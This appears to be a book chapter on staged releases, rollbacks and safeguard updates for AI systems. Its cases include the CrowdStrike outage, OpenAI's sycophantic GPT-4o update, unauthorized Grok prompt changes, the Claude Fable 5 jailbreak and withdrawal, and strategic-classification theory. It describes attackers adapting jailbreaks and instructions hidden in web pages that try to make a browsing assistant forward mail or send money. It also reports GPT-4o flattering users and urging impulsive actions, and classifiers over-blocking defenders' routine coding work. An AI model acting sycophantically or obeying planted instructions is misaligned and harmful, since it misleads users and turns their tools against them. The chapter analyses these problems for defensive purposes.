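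Engineers also have to distinguish a new fault from an old one. Suppose the old version already fails on one request in 10,000, so that ten failures a day are normal in the canary, and the update doubles the rate. A rule to stop at 20 failures in a day would rarely cause a false alarm, but on any given day it would miss the doubling almost half the time. A rule to stop at 45 failures in three days would take two days longer, but it would catch the doubling about 98% of the time, with less than a 1% chance of a false alarm.

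Engineers should write their stopping rules before the release starts. People who have spent weeks on an update are good at explaining away a bad number. They may also overreact if they watch too many numbers: with 20 independent measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, there is about an 18% chance that at least one goes off. For the browsing assistant, the rules might read:

> The team gives the update to 1% of accounts for three days. They roll it back at once if the assistant sends money or deletes files without the user's consent. They also roll it back if it wrongly blocks 45 or more bookings in a period when the old version would have blocked about 30. They pause the release if two expert testers object, even if the numbers look good. If nobody answers an alarm within ten minutes, the software rolls the update back automatically.

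### Security fixes and the unpatched route

If an update fixes a vulnerability that attackers know about, they can still exploit it through every account waiting for the update. A slow release does little harm when the update only makes an assistant more pleasant to use.

Attackers can also have more than one account. Suppose the fix has reached 90% of accounts, chosen at random. The chance that five accounts all have it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so an attacker with five accounts has about a 41% chance of holding at least one without the fix.

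| Share of accounts with the fix | Chance that someone with 1 account lacks it | Chance that someone with 5 accounts has one without it | The same with 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

If the fix has reached 1% of accounts by the first day, 10% by the second, 50% by the third and all of them by the fourth, the average account waits about 2.4 days. An attacker with five accounts almost certainly has at least one without the fix for the first two days and probably still has one on the third, so most of the protection comes at the end of the release.

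An attacker with accounts on both versions can also send the same prompt to each and learn what the fix changed. Applying the update to random requests instead of random accounts would be worse, because the attacker could resend a prompt until it reached the old version, which would take about ten tries at 90% coverage.

Developers can shorten the dangerous period by doing most of the checking in shadow mode, which gives attackers no sign that a fix is coming. They can then move quickly from the canary to full release.

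Engineers could also give the fix first to the accounts most likely to misuse the system, such as new accounts and those that have triggered safeguards before. An attacker would then need an old account with a clean record to reach the unfixed version, and such accounts are harder to get. But the accounts that get the fix first aren't a representative sample, so engineers would learn less about how it affects ordinary users.

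A developer can also protect the remaining accounts with a cruder measure, such as disabling a tool, until the fix reaches them. Engineers need a measure like this if they find a fault in the fix and have to roll it back, because the previous version still has the vulnerability. They should have a version with the vulnerability temporarily blocked ready before they start the release.

As with the first response, how fast to release the update depends on how widely the attack is known. If the jailbreak is public and enables serious harm, the developer may have to release faster and accept a greater risk of breaking something.

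### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, a security company, learned how much a fast defensive update can break. Its Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of attack. New versions of the software, including its AI models, went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also sent out small configuration files that specified new attack techniques for the software to look for. It designed these files to go out quickly and didn't release them in stages.

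According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on July 19 and reverted it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes the file reached enough computers to cause a worldwide outage. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems were caught in reboot loops.

The file contained pattern-matching rules, not an AI model, but any developer of safeguards could make the same mistake. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a February software version that introduced a type of rule with 21 input fields, although the code supplied only 20 values. The test rules had a wildcard in the last field, which matched any value, so the software never tried to read the missing one. One of the July rules required a specific value in that field,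 so the software tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist. Because the software runs deep inside the operating system, the error crashed Windows.

A separate program checked the file before release, but it also assumed there would be 21 inputs. CrowdStrike had relied on that program, a stress test from March and the success of four earlier rules of the same type. None of those rules had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence about it.

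Even a very small canary release would almost certainly have caught this fault, because it crashed machines soon after they received the file. A first stage covering one machine in a thousand would have hit about 8,000 of the machines that went down. There is also little sign that the update was urgent. It was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, so an hour's delay would probably have done customers very little harm.

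Reverting the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but a computer that keeps crashing can't easily download a correction. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days later.

The company now releases these files to a canary group and then to larger and larger groups, allowing time to collect data at each stage. It also lets customers choose when and where to install them. This protects customers from another bad file, but a hospital that waits a week for others to find the faults goes without the new defences during that time.

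### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small group of users first, and the results encouraged the company to release it. But the update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had looked good separately. One rewarded the model for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy under control.

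OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and has since called this the wrong decision. A larger trial would probably have made the company more confident about the release. Users can enjoy flattery, which was part of the fault, so the fault could have raised the scores that were supposed to detect it.

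OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system instructions to reduce the worst of the sycophancy, and on Monday it began to restore the previous model. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

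OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. This stopping rule is vague because it doesn't specify how many testers have to object or who decides. The account comes from OpenAI itself, but it is more credible because the company admitted overruling its testers.

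A rollback doesn't undo actions an agent has already taken, such as sending an email. An assistant with a memory may also keep notes that the faulty version wrote, including instructions that an attacker planted. Engineers therefore need to decide before a release which stored data they would restore along with the old version.

### Recording the whole configuration

Engineers can return to the previous version only if they know exactly what it was. A model's name isn't enough, because the same model may have run with several sets of instructions and several classifiers. An invented record for the browsing assistant shows what they need:

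| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | 212 |
| Model | Fixed snapshot of September 3 |
| System instructions | Version 48, approved by two named people |
| Action classifier | Version 17, blocks at scores above 0.62 |
| Tools and permissions | Read, click and type; ask before any payment |
| Monitoring | Version 9 |
| Test results | 1,600 cases compared with configuration 211; 40 hours of red teaming |
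| In service | 1% of accounts from October 5; all accounts from October 9 |
| Return to | Configuration 211 with payments switched off |

Each conversation's log should contain the configuration number. If an attack is discovered three weeks later, engineers can then find every other conversation that ran on the same vulnerable configuration. Pal and colleagues describe a similar practice at Uber, where the guardrail records the policy version with every decision. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes such versioned logs among the core components of an agent.

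The version number also links test results to the exact system tested. During a staged release, two versions of the model, two sets of instructions and two classifiers could be in service at once, which makes eight possible combinations. If engineers tested only the all-old and all-new combinations, the servers should block the other six.

### Who may change the instructions

Anyone who can edit a model's system instructions can change its answers for every user within minutes. On May 14, 2025, the chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is little evidence. Grok's maker, xAI (now SpaceXAI), blamed an unauthorized change to the instructions.

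VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone got around the company's review process and added an instruction for Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI didn't identify the person or explain how they got around the review.

xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and have a team watch for incidents around the clock. It had made a similar excuse before. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in February 2025 an xAI co-founder blamed a rogue employee for an unapproved change that made Grok briefly censor sources saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation.

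A review process provides little security if the live service accepts unreviewed instructions. The servers should reject any version without a recorded approval from a second person. This requirement could slow an emergency response, since changing the instructions is often the quickest measure available, as OpenAI found on that Sunday night. A developer can prepare for emergencies by approving a few standard restrictions in advance and letting a single engineer on duty apply them.

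Publishing the instructions lets outsiders check them, but only if the published copy is accurate. In July 2025 xAI blamed antisemitic replies from Grok on instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that this line was missing from the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he suggested publishing each new version automatically.

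### Fixed names, moving names and retirement

Companies that build products on someone else's model have less control over the configuration. They request a model by name, and some names always refer to the same snapshot while others switch to the newest one. With a fixed name, a company can keep using the version it tested. If the name switches to a newer version, the company gets improvements without any work, but its test results go out of date, perhaps overnight.

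From the 4.6 generation onwards, each Anthropic model name refers to one fixed snapshot, even when the name contains no date. Some earlier names were aliases, which in 2025 Anthropic typically pointed at a new snapshot within a week of its release. It advised customers to use dated names in finished products. Google offers "stable" names, which usually keep referring to the same model, and "latest" names, which move to newer ones. OpenAI sells dated snapshots, but its *Changelog* also lists names such as daybreak-blue-latest, for a service that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work, since defenders may reasonably prefer the newest model to a predictable one.

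A deployed system can change even when the model's name stays the same. Anthropic says it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing name. But when it retrained the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, the model was still called Fable 5. A customer who kept using the same model name could therefore have seen different answers to biology questions. Such a change is desirable when the classifier needs an urgent repair, but the customer's earlier tests no longer reflect how the service behaves.

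Fixed versions also don't last forever. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the policies of OpenAI and Google gave these minimum notice periods in late 2026:

| Company | Type of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publicly released | 60 days before retirement |
| OpenAI | Generally available | 6 months before retirement |
| OpenAI | Specialised variants and image models | 3 months before retirement |
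| OpenAI | Preview | Sometimes only about 2 weeks |
| Google | Preview | 2 weeks before retirement |
| Google | "Latest" names | 2 weeks before the name moves |

OpenAI allows itself to retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice that it would shut down two 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o. These appear to be generally available models, which normally get six months' notice, and OpenAI gives no specific reason for the shorter period.

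Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model. In August 2025, it generally promised at least six months' notice in *Model Deprecations*. Claude Opus 4.5, the model in Anthropic's two tests of browsing safeguards, will retire on January 22, 2027, 60 days after the announcement, which gives customers 60 days to repeat their own tests on a replacement. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose the chance to make comparisons when a model retires. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again at some point.

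Requests to a retired model on Anthropic's own service fail with an error, and Google's *Model versions* describes the same behaviour on Google's cloud. This is inconvenient for customers who missed the announcement, but safer than silently substituting a model they have never tested.

Old versions also need security fixes until the developer retires them. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 active models and two deprecated ones that still worked. An attacker who knows a jailbreak can try it on any of them that are open to the public, so fixing only the newest model may achieve little. Older models are usually less capable, which limits the harm, but the developer has to check this for each attack.

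When a developer retires a model, some hosted copies may remain available. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for models on Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version of Claude it manages on its cloud. OpenAI may let some customers keep using a model after its public shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity. Developers therefore need to record where each version is running and who can change it there. Otherwise an engineer may report that a fix is complete when it has reached only the company's own servers.

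### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them. Anyone who has downloaded the files can go on using, copying or altering them, whatever the developer releases later. SpaceXAI published an early model, Grok-1, and other users have made about 8,500 copies of its code repository on GitHub, which would remain if the original were deleted. That figure doesn't count downloads of the weights, but it gives some idea of how quickly control spreads to other people.

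This permanence can benefit customers. Uber's guardrail runs on an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on Uber's own servers. Pal and colleagues chose it partly because models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't consistently answer within a tenth of a second. Nobody outside Uber can change or retire Uber's copy, so its test results stay valid until Uber changes the system. But if the model's maker discovers a weakness and publishes a better version, Uber's engineers have to install it themselves.

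Once a model's weights are public, users who want to exploit a weakness have no reason to install a better version. The developer also can't add a classifier to copies on other people's machines, monitor how people use them or ban an account. Any staged release therefore has to happen before publication. The developer can first offer the model on its own servers, where it can still correct mistakes, and publish the weights months later. Even so, going by the canary arithmetic, rare misuse may not appear before then. If the published model is good at breaking into a certain kind of software, the most useful update may be to repair that software.

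## The withdrawal and repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its models, so it can withdraw one after release. It withdrew Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after launch, when the US government restricted who could use the model in response to a reported jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a new classifier. Most of the public technical evidence about the jailbreak and the repair comes from Anthropic, which disagreed with the government about whether the model needed to be withdrawn.

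### From release to withdrawal

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anthropic rates Claude Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and released it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. The public got Fable 5, which used classifiers to pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Bug bounty hunters had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

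Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

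A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

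Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. The first concession came on June 26, when Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that this did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for more than 18 days.

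### The repair and the evidence for it

Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report and send such requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the results. The main outside commentary on the technical evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic had privately shown her Amazon's report.

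| What Anthropic reports | What other people have said publicly |
|---|---|
| Three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested reproduced the exploit | Moussouris agrees that other models would find the same flaws, but gives no test results |
| The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | No independent figure |
| The government's testing centre tested the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong" | News reports that it tested both, but no published verdict |
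| The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding | Moussouris objects to the effect on defenders, but has no rate either |

The comparison with other models is Anthropic's strongest evidence that the bypass was minor. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could produce the exploit. Anyone with Amazon's report could repeat these tests, but Moussouris believed in June that she was the only outside expert who had read it.

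Moussouris explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Amazon's researchers tested the technique on open-source code with published vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted flaws. The tests therefore have the same weakness as demonstrating a jailbreak on Log4Shell today. The technique might still have got more out of Fable 5 on a harder target. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but describes no trials on vulnerabilities that weaker models had failed to find.

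Anthropic's 99% figure applies to one technique, and the company doesn't say how many attempts it made or how much it varied them. The 2024 rapid response experiments suggest that an attacker who changed the technique might succeed more than 1% of the time, and that one who kept trying might eventually get through. But Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

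The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre within the Commerce Department, gave a favourable verdict, but it is public only through Anthropic's account of it. Jacobs's *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* also reports that CAISI evaluated both sets of safeguards, but doesn't quote its findings. CAISI may not have been free to publish them. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials told CAISI in June to stop making its evaluations public.

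Lutnick's letters give only indirect support. On June 26 he wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he was deciding whether approved organisations could use Mythos 5. His June 30 letter covered both models. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that it cited Anthropic's promises to the government, and that the decision also rested on an updated assessment of the risk of the models reaching the wrong people. Neither letter, as reported, contains a test result. CAISI's verdict, if Anthropic relays it accurately, also applies to the safeguards that Amazon's researchers got past, so it doesn't show how much the repair improved them.

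### Whether the bypass justified a withdrawal

Amazon has said very little in public. A spokesperson told reporters that governments often consult large cloud providers about possible security risks and that Amazon doesn't share details of those discussions. It is unclear from this statement how serious Amazon thought the bypass was, or whether it wanted Anthropic to withdraw the model.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, made the government's fullest public case in a post on June 13, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that Fable 5 was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, the public would get abilities that Anthropic had called dangerous. He wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model,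 and reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused.

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic says that the first call contained no details and that the company never refused to fix anything. Fox Business also reports that the bypass gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, which is much worse than anything Anthropic or Moussouris describes. The government hasn't published evidence for that claim.

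Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, and that if each jailbreak justified a recall, companies could hardly release new models. More than 100 security researchers objected to the ban. Moussouris thinks the report showed ordinary defensive work, and that the ban took a good tool from defenders while attackers could keep using other models.

On June 12, however, officials knew less than they would two weeks later. A credible company had warned them about a model that its maker considered too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards, and British testers had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak. A pause of a few days to check the report would have been defensible. Restricting people by nationality is harder to justify, because nationality is weak evidence of whether someone would misuse a jailbreak. The order also covered Mythos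 5, whose vetted users already had the abilities that the bypass was supposed to expose.

The bypass may not have been the government's only concern. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had told officials that it was adding about 50 organisations to the 111 approved to use Mythos, and officials suspected that one of the new organisations had ties to China. Tom's Hardware also cites a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic says officials didn't raise this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If these worries drove the order, tests on weaker models could not have settled the dispute, because those tests address a different risk.

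It was also unclear what would count as a fix. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, pointed out that Anthropic could quickly block one technique, even if that was pointless, but nobody could promise there would never be another. Herrera and Nolan mention press reports that officials demanded guardrails that can't be bypassed. In the end, Anthropic made a specific fix of the kind Sacks said it had refused to make, and the government accepted it without a guarantee against future jailbreaks.

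The order's legal basis was disputed too. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also said that using software remotely isn't an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

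### Who should judge how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and the order had removed its best models from the market. Sacks argued that Anthropic was responsible for fixing any vulnerability, "big or small", and shouldn't play this one down. But if every model has some vulnerabilities, someone has to decide which ones can wait, and the developer usually knows the system best.

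Moussouris's review gives Anthropic's assessment some outside support. She has designed bug bounty programmes for Microsoft and the Pentagon, and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. However, Anthropic chose her, and she had spent years trying to loosen export controls on security tools. Amazon and the government could have answered her by publishing their reasoning, but did not, so the public had only one side of the technical case, which nobody else could properly check.

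The government didn't appear neutral either. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this was connected to the Fable 5 order. Even if he was right, a phone call and an unexplained letter gave Anthropic little to respond to. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

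Anthropic said on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process set out in law and based on technical facts, so the argument was partly about procedure. An independent laboratory with Amazon's report could have run the same cases on Fable 5 and several weaker models, then tried the technique on harder targets. CAISI could have done this, but results kept private can't reassure customers or other developers. The severity scale Anthropic published afterwards would help such a laboratory explain its findings, although it doesn't settle who should do the scoring.

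### Anthropic's commitments to the government

When the controls ended, Anthropic announced four commitments:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand while they test both.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them. Officials will also see its threat intelligence reports before publication.
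- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic also promised to have a team watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It said it would start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity.

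The industry standard is voluntary, but the government can penalise Anthropic for breaking its own promises. In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or circumstances changed. According to the letter, Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity.

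These commitments should make it less likely that officials first hear of a serious bypass from another company. But Anthropic promised to report "significant" jailbreaks, and it had considered this one insignificant. Its published commitments set no reporting deadline or severity threshold, so the same disagreement could happen again.

### The cost to users and the changes in Fable 5.1

The repair caused more false positives for customers who had nothing to do with the bypass. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users already found the model too restrictive before the new classifier. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She adds that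 other American developers now feel pressure to make their own safeguards oversensitive. Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests, but it may miss flaws that Fable 5 would have found.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

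Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company's newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before. It also says that users of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. The two measures differ because an intervention can also stop a harmful request.

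Anthropic doesn't say how much the June repair increased false positives, so customers can't tell whether Fable 5.1 is more or less restrictive than Fable 5 was at launch. If the repair had raised false positives by 50%, a 60% cut would leave them 40% below the launch level. If it had multiplied them by two and a half, the same cut would only return them to the launch level.

Part of the improvement also comes from a new rule that lets customers use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities. A weaker Opus model still handles requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) or scan compiled programs for flaws. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 60% comes from the new rule, so, as with the biology update, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier also became more accurate.

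The new policy permits much of what Amazon's researchers needed a bypass to do less than three months earlier. This fits Anthropic's claim that most of the behaviour in the report was low-risk, though not the one case in which Fable 5 wrote an exploit.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the cyber safeguards in either that model or Fable 5. That statement doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks. In November, Anthropic's launch page for Fable 5 still listed only the June suspension.

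## When the users are the adversary

Anthropic's repaired classifier for Fable 5 blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but people still wanted the same things from the model. Those who had hoped to use the technique could give up, switch to another model or look for a way around the new classifier. People who look for a way around it make an AI system harder to update than most products, because they study the update to decide what to try next.

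### How an update changes the threat it answers

Attackers can start by sending their old prompts to the new version. They vary the ones that fail and may share whatever works, so one person's success can give many others a way around the update. OpenAI built an automated attacker for its Atlas browser that uses a similar cycle of trial and revision. A staged release keeps the old version available, which makes it easier for outsiders to compare the two versions.

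Suppose 1,000 people misuse a system in a month, 700 of them with method A, 200 with method B and 100 with method C. An update then blocks method A completely. Engineers who replay last month's attacks will find that 70% fewer succeed. But if 500 of the 700 people switch to B or C, 800 people still misuse the system, a fall of only 20%. A monitor that looks only for method A will detect no misuse.

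The update may still have been worth making. Methods B and C were probably less popular for a reason, such as taking more skill or producing worse answers. To find out how much the update helped, engineers have to count harmful results from all methods for several weeks, while people switch from one method to another.

### From spam filters to strategic classification

Email providers had this problem long before AI assistants existed. Early spam filters learned which words were typical of spam, so spammers added ordinary words and broke up the suspicious ones with punctuation. When engineers taught the filters to spot those tricks, spammers found others. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes this contest as a game. The usual methods for handling drift don't fit it, the paper points out, because they allow the data to change over time but not in response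 to the classifier.

The game has two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier labels messages, and Adversary can alter the malicious ones before they arrive. Alterations can cost a spammer sales, because the altered message may no longer advertise the product. Adversary looks for the cheapest changes that will get a message through, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. If delivery is worth one cent, Adversary will use a disguise that loses 0.3 cents in sales but not one that loses 1.2 cents. Classifier can therefore win without recognising every disguise, as long as the ones it misses cost more than delivery is worth.

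Dalvi and colleagues had the players take turns because it was generally impractical to compute a pair of strategies that neither player would want to change. Classifier starts out unaware of Adversary, Adversary makes its best reply, and Classifier prepares for that reply. In their experiments, a spam filter built this way could do much better than an ordinary one. However, they mainly analysed one move by each player and assumed that each knew the other's costs and methods. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that attackers know the classifier perfectly. Using real spam data, they showed that attackers can efficiently learn enough about some simple classifiers to get past them.

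Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, applied the idea to people who aren't malicious. Their example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well, and starts using the number of books to decide whom to admit. Parents respond by filling the attic with books that nobody reads. The model works as follows:

1. A player called Jury publishes a classifier, *f*, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each applicant.
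2. A player called Contestant, who knows *f*, can change an applicant's details from *x* to *y* at a cost of *c*(*x*, *y*).
3. Jury scores a point if *f*'s decision on the altered details matches the right decision for the original ones. Contestant's payoff is *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection (−1) into an acceptance (+1), so it will make any change that achieves this for less than 2. Suppose the school wants families who already own at least 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.05. If it sets the bar at 100, every family with 61 to 99 books will buy enough to get in. If it sets the bar at 139, a family with 100 books will buy 39 more for 1.95, but a family with 99 won't buy the 40 it needs because they would cost 2. The school then admits exactly the families it wanted, but those with fewer than 139 books have to buy books they don't need.

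Jury has to commit to a classifier before Contestant responds, which makes this a Stackelberg game. A developer that releases a safeguard is in much the same position. Its honest users also adapt, whereas the innocent senders in Dalvi and colleagues' model never do. If a safeguard wrongly blocks a nurse's question about a lethal dose, the nurse will reword it, much as an attacker would. Rewording after a refusal is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and a safeguard that treats it as strong evidence will penalize honest users it has already wrongly blocked.

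Both games suggest building safeguards around whatever an attacker can't easily change. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a review, but removing a link to malicious software would defeat the purpose of posting it. Similarly, someone who hides instructions in a web page can phrase them in many ways, but still needs the browsing assistant to carry them out, for example by forwarding mail or sending money. That is a good reason to check the assistant's actions, as Anthropic's newest browsing classifier does.

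The theory helps less with choosing the best classifier. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for cases like the books, where the cost depends on how much more the new position is worth than the old one. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no fast method is known or expected. Rewording a prompt is probably one of the hard cases, since a single easy trick can make a request that the classifier would block look quite different.

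Later papers relax some of the assumptions. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023), the classifier is applied to a long sequence of people and can change after each one, which is closer to updating a safeguard. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) covers the case where Jury keeps the classifier secret and people must estimate it from what they observe.

### How long it takes to close every gap

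In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask whether a developer that keeps finding and repairing weaknesses will ever finish. They begin with a fixed list of *N* possible attacks and make three assumptions. In every round of testing, each attack that still works has at least an *e* chance of being discovered. The developer repairs whatever it discovers before the next round. Later updates never undo a repair.

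Under these assumptions, each attack survives *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − *e*)ᵗ. The probability that at least one of the *N* attacks survives is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, and so at most *N*(1 − *e*)ᵗ. To reduce this to *d*, the developer needs at most about ln(*N*/*d*)/*e* rounds. For 10,000 attacks, a 1% chance of discovery and 95% confidence (*d* = 0.05), that is 1,221 rounds.

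| Possible attacks | Minimum chance of discovery per round | Rounds for 95% confidence that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 245 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1,221 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 1,682 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 12,207 |

The number of attacks has little effect on how long the job takes. A list 100 times as long adds only 38% to the time, because the team works on all the attacks at once. How hard they are to find matters far more. If the attacks are ten times harder to find, the job takes ten times as long. A developer would therefore gain more from finding obscure attacks faster than from shortening the list.

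Running 1,221 rounds would take more than 23 years at one a week, or more than three years at one a day. Most of the benefit comes much sooner. After a year of daily rounds, on average no more than about 255 of the 10,000 attacks would still work, though an attacker needs only one of them.

### Testing the assumptions

The chance *e* has to hold even for the attack that is hardest to find, so a team's average success rate is a poor estimate of it. Suppose automated tools can't find a certain attack, while human testers have a 5% chance of finding it in each round they run. If humans run one round in ten, the overall chance is 0.5% a round. If they run none, the chance is zero and the attack stays open no matter how many rounds the tools run.

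Even if the chance of discovering an attack falls over time, someone will eventually find it as long as the chance falls slowly enough. This is the case if the chance is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that nobody ever finds it. The chances could easily fall this quickly if testers lose interest in an old product. Developers also discover some attacks through incidents, but Majumdar and Chavan note that these discoveries can prevent a repeat, not the original harm.

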